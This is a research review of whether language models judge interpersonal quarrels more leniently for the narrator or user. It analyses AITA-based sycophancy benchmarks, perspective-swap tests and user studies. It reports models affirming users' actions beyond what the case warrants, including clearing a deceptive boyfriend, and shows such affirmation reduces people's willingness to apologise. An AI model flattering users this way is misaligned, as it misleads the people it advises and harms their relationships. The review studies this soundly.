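# Do first-person framing and stated intentions bias language models' moral verdicts?

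## What a biased verdict would look like

People often describe a quarrel with a partner, relative or colleague to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude and ask whether they were in the wrong. The large language model behind the chatbot then has one side of the story. One question is whether it judges the person telling the story more leniently than it would judge the same person in someone else's account. This question belongs to research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm its user more than the case warrants. Another is whether the model lets good intentions excuse bad results more readily than human observers do. This relates to the psychology of blame, which has found that people weigh both what someone intended and what happened as a result.

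In an invented case, Marta loses her job and tells her brother Paul. Paul writes to a chatbot, "My sister lost her job and was too proud to ask for help. I was worried about her rent, so I told our mother. Now my sister won't speak to me. Was I wrong?" Marta writes, "I told my brother in confidence that I'd lost my job, and I asked him not to tell our mother, who is ill. He told her the same day and she rang me in tears. I've stopped answering his calls. Was I wrong?"

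A judge who knew everything in both accounts would have to give Paul and Marta the same verdict on Paul. The judge could consistently tell both that Paul was wrong, because Marta's request for silence outweighed a worry about rent, or tell both that nobody behaved badly. It would be inconsistent to tell Paul that his concern excuses him and then tell Marta that he betrayed her, because the verdict on Paul would then depend on who had asked.

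The narrator is the person who tells the story as "I", and the other party is the person the narrator is in conflict with. Narrator bias is a change in the verdict on someone because they are the narrator. Paul's account leaves out Marta's request, so a judge who read only his version could excuse him without being biased.

### What changes along with the narrator

First-person framing changes several things at once. When Paul tells the story instead of Marta, the pronouns change, and Paul becomes the user, the person who both supplies the story and reads the answer. He also picks different facts, writes in a different tone and makes claims about his own motives. Any of these differences could change the verdict.

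The smallest change in framing is to change only the pronoun. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested this by giving models the same belief from the same computer science professor, once in the first person and once in the third. First-person framing produced more sycophancy, according to the summary of that work in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). *SWAY* (2026) cites other controlled experiments with similar results.

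A test on moral cases, which measured whether models clear someone of blame rather than agree with a belief, came out differently. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were at fault and rewrote them in the third person, with the writer as "Person A". A pair of answers scored 1 if the model put less fault on the writer in the first-person version, 0 if it put more, and 0.5 if the verdict stayed the same. Three recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, which means almost no net change. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56. The rewriting removed both the "I" and the sign that the user was a party to the quarrel, so the scores reflect the combined effect of the two changes.

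A model might favour the user because it gives the user's word more weight or because it tailors its answer to please the user as a reader. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, separated these explanations using factual multiple-choice questions accompanied by a claim supporting a wrong answer. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. The results changed little when only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer. If the same holds for quarrels, a model could side with Paul because it gives his word too much weight, without tailoring its verdict to please him.

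A changed verdict is not plainly an error when the two accounts include different facts, because a one-sided story gives the model different evidence, which can justify a different conclusion. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) build their measure of sycophancy in *BASIL* on this point. They ask a model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion stated by the user as "I". Some movement between the first condition and the others may be a reasonable response to new information. They count as sycophantic only the extra movement when the user replaces the third party.

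The equivalent for quarrels is a perspective swap, which presents the same conflict twice, with the same facts but a different party as narrator. This is hard to do well. Researchers have used software to retell Reddit conflicts from the other side, and Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the retold posts in one such set had lost important details.

A judge could learn something about Paul from remorse in his tone, but mostly not from a wounded or confident style. Such a style could still properly change how gently the judge words the verdict.

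### AITA as a source of cases and a human standard

Many of the experiments draw on AITA, the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where posters describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. It had 24.5 million members in August 2026. Readers comment with one of five verdicts, and the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) sets the official one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models much the same five options. Each label except the last implies a verdict on both people:

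| Verdict | Who is at fault | Narrator | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA ("You're the Asshole") | The poster | Blamed | Cleared |
| NTA ("Not the Asshole") | The other party | Cleared | Blamed |
| ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") | Everyone | Blamed | Blamed |
| NAH ("No Assholes Here") | No one | Cleared | Cleared |
| INFO | More information needed | Open | Open |

Studies often merge the labels. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), for example, counts YTA and ESH as "poster at fault", and NTA and NAH as "poster not at fault". Merging the labels this way keeps the verdict on the narrator but loses the verdict on the other party, and testing for narrator bias requires both.

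AITA gives researchers a very large stock of real quarrels with human verdicts. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments, and sorted the posts into 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises and unintended harm. They then asked a representative sample of 510 Americans about times when they had worried about being in the wrong. The types common on AITA were also common in that sample (a correlation of 0.73), so the dilemmas, at least, are not peculiar to Reddit. The types that AITA's voters condemned most also tended to draw harsher judgments in the sample (a correlation of 0.68).

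The verdicts are a weaker standard than the dilemmas. The voters are self-selected, and Reddit's users are younger than the public, with 44% aged 18 to 29. The posters are self-selected too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, found that 76.4% of 10,826 posts received NTA and 17% received YTA. They suggest that people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have plainly done wrong. A program that always answered NTA would therefore agree with the forum on about three posts out of four.

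Other readers can also disagree with the top comment. Isley and colleagues asked 200 people for their own views on posts from the forum. When both the top comment and a model blamed the poster, participants still judged the poster not in the wrong 27% of the time.

A current model that matches an old Reddit verdict may have memorised it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 so that the models they tested would not have trained on them, and left out newer models that probably had. Reddit's voters also read only the narrator's account, as the model does. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write of the "privilege" of being the original poster. If that privilege sways voters, a model could agree with them perfectly and share their narrator bias.

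### Measuring the gap

A high rate of clearing posters does not show narrator bias either. In the same study Claude Haiku, a small model since superseded, answered NTA to 86.9% of the posts, about ten points more than Reddit did. Haiku may have favoured narrators, or it may have been lenient about the kind of conduct posters describe. It saw each conflict only from the poster's side, so the figure is consistent with either explanation.

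Two rates can. In a set of perspective swaps, let *N* be the share of verdicts that clear a person when that person narrates, and let *O* be the share that clear the same person when the other party narrates the same events. Then:

narrator gap = *N* − *O*

general leniency = (*N* + *O*) / 2

The narrator gap is how much more often a person is cleared of blame when narrating (*N*) than when the other party narrates (*O*). General leniency is the tendency to clear people no matter who tells the story, measured by the average of the two rates. Because both parties take a turn as narrator, each person counts once in *N* and once in *O*, so who was really in the right cancels out of the gap.

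Two hypothetical models show why both general leniency and the narrator gap matter. Model 1 clears the narrator 80% of the time and the other party 40%. Model 2 clears both 60% of the time. They have the same general leniency, 60%, but Model 1 has a narrator gap of 40 points and Model 2 has a gap of 0. Model 1 would therefore be more likely to clear Paul if he asked than if Marta did, while Model 2 would be equally likely to clear him in either case.

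A neutral version tells the same conflict in the third person, with neither party as narrator, and can show where the gap comes from. If Model 1 clears people 40% of the time in neutral versions, the whole gap comes from favoring the narrator. If it clears them 60% of the time, being the narrator raises the rate by 20 points and being the other party lowers it by 20.

A common alternative is to count how often a model acquits both sides of a conflict. In *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) restrict a model to YTA or NTA and report the share of conflicts in which it answers NTA to both sides. They call this moral sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defends the measure because favouring both opposing users "requires inconsistent moral judgments". That is right under AITA's definitions,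 where NTA means the other party is to blame. But a model that finds nobody at fault can answer NTA to both sides without being inconsistent, because neither label lets it clear both parties.

Suppose Model 1 clears both narrators in 60% of conflicts and one of the two in the rest, so it clears 80% of narrators overall. Suppose Model 2 clears both people in 60% of conflicts and neither in the rest, whoever narrates. Both models have a double-acquittal rate of 60%, but only Model 1 has a narrator gap.

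### Sycophancy and narrator bias

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of these experts, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify, especially when a model defers to the user as a person through tone or softened feedback. Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy broadly, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", a person's desired self-image, and counting excessive protection of the user's face as sycophancy. Isley and colleagues object that this can penalise good manners. When they had a model rewrite human comments to sound more open to the poster's view, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the comments scored as more sycophantic. Narrator bias concerns only the verdict, so a reply that acknowledges Paul's worry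 but still tells him he was wrong does not show it.

Bias towards the narrator also differs from sycophancy when the user is not a party to the quarrel. If a friend pastes Paul's account into a chatbot and asks who was at fault, Paul is still the narrator, but any sycophancy would be towards the friend.

The least deferential model is not always the best judge, either. In the factual tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%, although half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 resisted users partly because it resisted suggestions in general. A model could similarly reach a narrator gap of 0 by mostly ignoring what any narrator says, so a small gap is a good sign only if the verdict also changes when the facts do.

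### Stated and established intentions

Paul says that he told their mother because he was worried about the rent. This is a stated intention, a motive the narrator claims without independent evidence. If a third-person text reported as fact that Paul acted out of worry, that would be an established intention, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it. In one of Atwell and colleagues' tasks, the model judges an action after reading the situation, the relevant norm and the person's established intentions. AITA posts mostly give stated intentions. Yudkin and colleagues found that unintended harms drew 34.7% blaming votes and intentional harms 39.2%, but the posters themselves described what they had meant to do.

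Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how far a stated intention should move a judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge starts with a 50% probability that Paul meant well, that 95% of people who meant well would say so, and that 80% of people who did not would say so too. Paul's claim then raises the probability that he meant well to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.400), or about 54%. The increase is small because the claim is easy to make whether or not it is true. A model that treats the claim as settled is in effect raising the probability to 100%.

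An exchange printed by Cheng and colleagues may show a biased verdict. A man had spent part of a two-year relationship pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed, and GPT-4o cleared him because his actions seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply could reflect too much trust in a flattering account of his motives, or a view that even sincere good motives excuse deception. Only the second explanation concerns the moral weight of intentions, and a test for it must use a text that establishes what the motive was.

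## Reddit conflicts retold from the other side

ELEPHANT contains 1,591 perspective swaps made from AITA posts. Cheng and colleagues began with 2,000 posts that readers had judged NTA. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, pick out the posts in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrite each from that person's side. In each pair, the poster narrates the original and the wrongdoer narrates the retelling.

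Between March and September 2025 they gave both versions to 11 models and told them to answer YTA or NTA. On average the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs, and this share is the benchmark's score. The paper also breaks down the remaining pairs, shown here as percentages:

| Model | Both cleared (the score) | Only the poster cleared | Only the wrongdoer cleared | Both blamed | No usable verdict on at least one version |
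|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 27 | 3 | 4 | 51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 41 | 16 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 73 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 56 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 6 | 36 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56 | 8 | 28 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 67 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
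| Llama-3-8B | 68 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 48 | 24 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the table is still useful for judging the score. Claude and Gemini share the lowest score for different reasons. Claude often answered with neither label, and the score counts those pairs as passes. When Claude gave two verdicts, it cleared both narrators 31% of the time. Gemini nearly always answered, but it often blamed both narrators or only the poster. GPT-5 scored worse than Gemini, yet it agreed with Reddit's readers (poster cleared, wrongdoer blamed) in 73% of pairs, compared with 41% for Gemini.

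The ranking of models also changes with the scenarios used. In a second paired test, Cheng and colleagues used 858 scenarios in which someone breaks a social norm from one of 75 countries. They wrote one prompt from the person who broke the norm and another from the person who took offence, then counted how often a model told both that they were right. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 11% of cases and Qwen in 22%, far below their AITA scores, while Gemini's rate rose from 15% on AITA to 49%. If each model had a fixed tendency to side with the narrator, the two rankings should have been more similar.

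### How a model without narrator bias could score 48%

Suppose a model clears 80% of posters and 60% of wrongdoers, no matter which of them tells the story. If the two verdicts are independent, so that clearing one person makes it neither more nor less likely to clear the other, the model clears both in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs. A second model might clear people at the same rates when they narrate, and much less often when the other party does:

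| Person judged | Narrator | Even-handed model clears | Biased model clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Poster | 80% | 80% |
| Poster | Wrongdoer | 80% | 40% |
| Wrongdoer | Wrongdoer | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongdoer | Poster | 60% | 20% |
| **Score** | | **48%** | **48%** |
| **Narrator gap** | | **0 points** | **40 points** |

The even-handed model may well be too soft on wrongdoers, but it is consistent. ELEPHANT's results cannot distinguish it from a model that favors the narrator, because the benchmark collects verdicts on each person only when that person is narrating.

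Separating them requires one more condition, in which the other party tells the story and the model judges the same person. The easiest way to add it is to ask the model about both people after each version and let it clear both or blame both. Other experiments force a choice between the parties, so the model can't clear both.

The invented rates are close to the real ones. Among pairs with two usable verdicts, the 11 models cleared on average 80% of posters and 67% of wrongdoers. For every model, the product of its two rates is within three percentage points of its double-clearance rate. A close match is almost guaranteed for some models, because one of their rates is close to 100%. But Gemini cleared 57% of posters and 31% of wrongdoers, so its double-clearance rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 31%. The product is 18% and the actual rate is 15%. For Mistral-7B, the product is 49%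 and the actual rate is 50%.

Matching each post with its own retelling made very little difference to the scores. They would have been nearly the same if Cheng and colleagues had shuffled the pairs, for example by matching a quarrel about a wedding with a retold quarrel about a car.

The YTA and NTA answers don't establish the size of the narrator gap. The average gap would be 47 points if every NTA also meant that the other party was to blame, as it does under AITA's rules, but 0 if the models would have given the same verdict on each person no matter who told the story.

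### What the retellings changed

A model can be right to clear both narrators if the original and the retelling describe different conduct, as some of the pairs printed in the paper do. In one original, an aunt asks whether she was wrong not to give her niece money for graduation. In the retelling, the niece asks whether she was wrong to feel "disappointed and undervalued" after three weeks at her aunt's house. A reader could reasonably clear the aunt for giving no money and the niece for being disappointed.

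Other retellings soften the act or supply an excuse. One poster was angry that his mother-in-law had screamed at his wife until she took their crying baby out of the car seat on a highway. In the retelling, the mother-in-law first asks whether she was wrong to yell at her son-in-law, who had "refused to do anything" to calm the child, and adds that she was "worried sick". In another pair, a man describes his girlfriend as so jealous that she checks his social media. In her version, she says she has always struggled with jealousy and has been open about it, which turns his complaint into a rather likeable admission. GPT-4o wrote these expressions of worry and candour, which are a form of stated intention.

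Retellings that still include the narrator's offence are better evidence that a model is too easy on its narrator. In one, a mother repeats her words to her daughter, "you are young and stupid." Gemini blamed her, but GPT-4o cleared her.

The verdicts suggest that the retold texts favour their narrators. Four models cleared wrongdoers more often than posters: Qwen (100% against 62%), Mistral-7B (87% against 56%), Llama-4-Scout (86% against 65%) and Llama-3-8B (92% against 80%). Narrator bias and general leniency would help both narrators, so neither explains why the person in the wrong did better. The most likely cause is how the retold texts were written. Cheng and colleagues found that the models' longer replies also affirmed the retold narrators more than the original ones, and they name the machine-written text as a possible reason and a key limitation.

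The prompt in their appendix tells GPT-4o to replace "Am I the asshole" with "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?", a question about the original poster. A model that answered NTA to both versions would be consistently clearing the poster, but the score would still count the pair as sycophantic. Most of the printed retellings ask about their own narrator instead, so the problem may affect few pairs.

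Cheng and colleagues assume that people would endorse only one side of each conflict, but the votes they rely on came from Reddit users who had read only the original poster's account, not the retelling. Since most AITA posts end in NTA, some of the people judged to be in the wrong might also have been voted NTA if they had posted their own accounts.

Wang audited the benchmark in early 2026, in a five-week project for a course on AI safety, and found that about half of the retellings had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful retellings lowered the double-clearance rate by 13 percentage points. Poor retellings therefore account for part of the score, but the rate remained substantial without them. The 13 points are a rough estimate, because the faithful half may contain different kinds of conflict from the half that Wang dropped.

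Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 cleared both narrators in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3. Wang suggests that reasoning may make moral verdicts more consistent, but it may equally have made R1 stricter with everyone, which would also lower that percentage. From R1's written reasoning, Wang concluded that, with just two labels, quite different behaviours may produce the same answer. Changing the prompt did produce evidence of real sycophancy, particularly where the model was already unsure.

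### Taking out the "I"

If models clear both narrators because each one says "I", removing the "I" should help. Cheng and colleagues tried this remedy by rewriting the prompts in the third person, with "someone" as the main character. The average score rose from 48% to 54%, with gains in eight of the 11 models, including GPT-5 (22% to 36%) and Qwen (62% to 98%).

The three models whose scores fell (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B) also became much less likely to give a usable verdict. Among pairs with two verdicts, the average double-clearance rate rose from 52% to 69%, and it did not fall in any model. Most of the rise came from models clearing more of the posters, 80% in the first person and 95% in the third, while the share of wrongdoers they cleared went from 67% to 71%. The score got worse largely because the models agreed more often with Reddit's readers about the original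 posts.

This counts against the idea that the first-person pronoun led models to excuse wrongdoers. It also fits Isley and colleagues' finding that rewriting posts in the third person had almost no effect on more recent models. But each rewritten post still gave only one party's account, with that party's choice of facts and excuses. The models also often still addressed the main character as "you", as if the "someone" in the post were the user. For example, when asked whether "this person" would be wrong to skip a niece's birthday trip to the beach, Claude replied that "you would not be the asshole".

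The rewriting changed the models' tone but did not make them harder on wrongdoers. Models offered emotional validation to both narrators in 33% of pairs, down from 60%, and gave both only indirect suggestions in 14%, down from 41%. A reader would have found the replies cooler and more direct, and might have taken them for more impartial.

### Other remedies, and a possible cause in training data

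Cheng and colleagues also tried plain instructions, such as telling a model to be validating only when appropriate. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B tended to apply these instructions to nearly every prompt or almost none.

Changing the model itself produced some good scores that mean little. Inference-time intervention adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, here to make it more truthful. It cut Llama-3-8B's score from 68% to 25%, but the adjusted model failed to give two usable verdicts in 75% of pairs and cleared both narrators in nearly all the others. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A version of Llama-3-8B trained this way against several kinds of sycophancy at once scored a perfect 0%, but it also gave no usable verdict in 75% of pairs and blamed both people in most of the rest.

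A more promising attempt trained the same model to favour particular values in everyday dilemmas. Training it to favour responsibility lowered its score from 69% to 23%, while training it to favour honesty lowered the score only to 59%. A model that values responsibility more might well blame everyone more, so even the larger drop could reflect the model becoming less lenient in general.

To look for the source of the affirmation, Cheng and colleagues examined preference data, the collections of paired answers, one marked as better, that developers use to train models. In three such collections, 38% of the preferred answers to personal advice questions were emotionally validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Indirect suggestions appeared in 58% of the preferred answers and 54% of the rejected ones. Both differences are statistically significant but small, though training can amplify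 small differences.

Overall, preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's framing of the problem. In a fourth collection, which Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless models, the overall figure combined two opposite patterns. Among the examples about helpfulness, 79% of preferred answers accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones. Among those about harmlessness, rejected answers accepted it more often, probably because the preferred answers often refused the request. These results don't measure verdicts on blame, but they give a plausible reason why models would sound supportive and a weaker reason why they would find the narrator blameless.

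### What affirmation does to users

In a companion study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how such replies affect the people who receive them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, they report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 50%.

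The 49% is best read as a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 points higher. On 2,000 AITA posts, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose only posts with a YTA verdict from readers. The general advice rates exclude every reply that took no explicit position, so a typical model's rate is based on only 885 of 3,027 questions.

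The experiments on users are more informative. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four AITA conflicts where readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

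In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how the affirmed group differed from the other:

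| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they knew more about them than any reply could reflect. Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed source significantly affected either rating, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Cheng and colleagues also analysed the messages that participants wrote to the other person. Of the participants who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed.

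One possible reason is that the affirming chatbot rarely brought up the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of its messages in the live chat suggested considering it. Participants still rated affirming replies as higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the source of the advice. A developer who trains on user ratings would therefore have some reason to keep a chatbot affirming.

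All three experiments compared affirmation with disapproval, without a neutral group. The researchers had considered including one, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore hard to say how much of each difference came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. This matters most in the live chat, where the disapproving model was instructed to condemn users whatever they had done. Some of those users had presumably behaved quite well, and ended up more willing to apologise than they should have been.

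## The same dispute told by each party in turn

A model that can answer NTA to every narrator can clear everyone without contradicting itself. It can't do so if it must take a side in each dispute. Lech Mazur, who publishes language-model benchmarks on GitHub, built a test that requires models to take a side. The March 2026 version tested 16 models on 199 disputes.

Each dispute has five versions. One is neutral, and the other four are first-person accounts, one plain and one emotional from each party. After reading a version, the model picks a side or answers that there isn't enough information.

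### Why leniency drops out

If the test included Paul and Marta's quarrel, a model that picked a side both times could give four pairs of answers:

| Side taken when Paul narrates | Side taken when Marta narrates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | Paul | Consistent |
| Marta | Marta | Consistent |
| Paul | Marta | Sides with both narrators |
| Marta | Paul | Rejects both narrators |

A tendency to avoid blaming people might lead a model to choose neither Paul nor Marta, but it would not explain why a model would pick Paul when he narrates and Marta when she does.

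The measures defined earlier show the same thing. Count taking a person's side as clearing that person and blaming the other. Each choice then clears exactly one of the two people, so *N* + *O* = 100%, and general leniency is 50% for every model. Only the narrator gap can differ between models:

narrator gap = share of disputes in which the model sides with both narrators − share in which it rejects both

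If the model sides with each narrator in turn, the neutral version helps identify which telling changed its verdict. For example, if the model sided with Marta in the neutral version, Paul's telling changed the verdict.

*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) uses a similar forced choice for factual bets. In one example, the user says that a friend named Everest as the tallest mountain while the user named Kilimanjaro, and the model must answer "You" or "Friend". "You" is factually wrong, so a researcher can identify the error without reversing the roles. A quarrel has no known correct answer, so the researcher needs the model's verdicts on both tellings to find an error.

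If a forced-choice question always lists the narrator first, a model that tends to pick the first option will appear to favor narrators. Alternating the order prevents this.

### Rejecting both narrators as a control

A model can also side with both narrators by accident. In a close dispute, a small difference in wording between the two tellings might change which party the model favors. How often the model makes the opposite error, rejecting both narrators, shows how often this happens.

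Let *p* be the probability that a model takes Paul's side, and assume it doesn't depend on who narrates. If the two answers are independent, the model sides with both narrators, picking Paul in his telling and Marta in hers, with probability *p*(1 − *p*). It rejects both, picking Marta in Paul's telling and Paul in Marta's, with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. These probabilities are equal however uncertain the model is, so if one error is more common than the other, that is evidence that the narrator's identity matters.

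Running the same prompt several times would be a weaker control. It would measure the randomness in the model's answers but not the effect of rewording the story, which every perspective swap involves.

Across the 16 models, Mazur counted 254 cases of siding with both narrators and 231 of rejecting both. These are about 8.0% and 7.3% of the 3,184 combinations of 16 models and 199 disputes. The difference, 0.7 percentage points, is the average narrator gap, excluding disputes in which a model declined to choose. If the 485 contradictions were independent and equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time. The benchmark therefore gives no good evidence that these models favour narrators on average, although counting only the 254 cases would suggest that they do.

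The average combines models with very different habits:

| Model | Sided with both narrators | Rejected both narrators |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 31.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5% | 21.1% |
| All 16 models | 8.0% | 7.3% |

Mistral Large 3 and GPT-4.1 together account for about 100 of the 254 cases. Mistral sided with both narrators in nearly a third of disputes, which is suspicious even without knowing its rejection rate. An unbiased model would be expected to do so in at most a quarter of disputes, the maximum of *p*(1 − *p*), even if it tossed a coin for every verdict. Mistral's excess over that ceiling is about two standard errors, so it is probably more than luck. GPT-4.1's rate of 19.1% is below the ceiling, so we need its rejection rate to tell how much of it is bias.

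Gemini 3.1 Pro has the reverse problem. If Paul and Marta each asked it about their quarrel, both might well get a verdict against them. It sided with both narrators in one dispute and against both in 42, which gives it a narrator gap of about −21 points. Noise would almost never produce a split this lopsided. A ranking based only on siding with both narrators would place Gemini among the best models, although its verdict depended on the narrator in more than a fifth of the disputes.

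People tend to leave out what counts against them, so some suspicion of narrators is sensible. But in a perspective swap, both tellings are supposed to contain the same facts. A model that judges each narrator more harshly for probable omissions will therefore give contradictory verdicts, just as a model that believes each narrator too readily will.

In a small comparison of how models interpret ambiguous social situations, *What Did They Mean?* (2026) also counts both how often models went along with the story's interpretation and how often they reversed it. They went along with it in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, and reversed it in 3 first-person prompts and 6 third-person ones. Both differences suggest that models favour the narrator, but with so few prompts either could be due to chance. The largest difference was in stories about teachers and students,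 where models went along with the interpretation in four of nine first-person prompts and none of nine third-person ones.

### When the model declines to choose

"Insufficient information" is often a reasonable answer to a one-sided story, but it complicates the ranking. Suppose two models each side with both narrators in 20% of the disputes where they choose a side both times. If one chooses both times in all 200 disputes and the other in only 50, they make this error 40 times and 10 times. Their error rates across all 200 disputes are then 20% and 5%, although they are equally biased when they choose a side. Abstention distorts the position of Grok 4.20, an xAI model, in Mazur's ranking for this reason.

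Dividing by the number of disputes a model decided corrects that problem but creates another. A cautious model may give a verdict only when one side is plainly right, and changing the narrator would rarely change those verdicts. Its rate would then look low because the disputes it decided were easier. The fairest comparison between two models uses only the disputes that both decided and reports how many there were.

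Counting contradictions also misses a milder form of bias. A model might side with Paul when he narrates but answer "insufficient information" when Marta does. The two answers don't contradict each other, but Paul still gains by telling the story. The original definition of the narrator gap captures this if *N* and *O* are shares of all tellings, including those in which the model abstains. Here the model sides with the narrator in one of the two tellings and with the other party in neither, so the gap is 50 points.

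A model that always abstained would have a gap of 0 but be useless as a judge, so the gap should be reported with the abstention rate.

### Emotional wording

People rarely describe a fresh quarrel in neutral language. The emotional versions test whether distress in the telling changes the verdict beyond the effect of changing the narrator. Contradictory verdicts on the two plain accounts cannot come from emotional language, so they serve as the baseline. The effect of emotion is the difference between the results for the emotional pair and the plain pair.

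If emotional writing makes a model favor the narrator, the model should side with both narrators more often and reject both less often. If it only makes the facts harder to follow, both errors should become more common. A model biased against emotional narrators would mainly reject both more often. Any of these effects could raise the total number of contradictions, so a rise alone would not show that emotional appeals work.

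*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that emotional context does increase sycophancy. One of its comparisons sets seven models' independent judgments of AITA posts against their replies to the user. The verdict moved from YTA to NTA far more often than from NTA to YTA:

| Model | YTA to NTA | NTA to YTA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.3% | 4.0% |
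| GPT-5 | 40.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.7% | 0% |

Random changes in verdict are unlikely to explain such a one-sided shift. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of emotional wording, because the model's task also changes from judging a person to answering that person. The other party also never narrates the dispute, so a model that became more lenient towards everyone when writing to a user would produce the same pattern.

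### What the disputes can represent

Mazur used generated disputes, which makes it easier to keep the facts the same in every version. In real quarrels, each party may remember different events, and part of a narrator's advantage comes from choosing what to mention. The benchmark keeps those choices constant, so it measures how far a model favours the narrator when both parties offer the same facts.

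The disputes are also unusually close, because Mazur kept only 199 of the original 448, selecting for balance between the parties. This makes the test more sensitive, since a slight preference for the narrator can change the verdict in a close case but not in a lopsided one. It also produces more contradictions of every kind. An unbiased model that picks Paul 50% of the time will side with both narrators 25% of the time, but one that picks him 90% of the time will do so only 9% of the time. Mistral's 31.2% is therefore probably higher than it would be for typical AITA posts, where readers usually find one person plainly in the right.

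No human sample judged the same versions, so the benchmark can show that a model is inconsistent but not that it is worse than a person. People might also side with each narrator in turn, perhaps more often than the models do. The benchmark also cannot show which party deserved to win, so a model could be perfectly consistent and favour the wrong person every time. One author alone decided what counted as balanced or emotional, and another author's set could give a different ranking.

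### Chat apps and later models

Most benchmarks send prompts through an API, the connection developers use to reach a model. The public mostly uses apps such as ChatGPT, where the company may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, by Alek Klem and Uwe Peters, tests whether this difference matters. In May 2026, they gave four models 1,000 of ELEPHANT's paired AITA posts through both the API and the apps. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model during the study, so the researchers set their software to select GPT-5.3.

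The table shows how often each model answered NTA to both narrators. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and 0 is the lowest:

| Model | API, default settings | API, temperature 0 | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 10.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | Not available | 44.6% |
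| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 88.9% | 43.0% |

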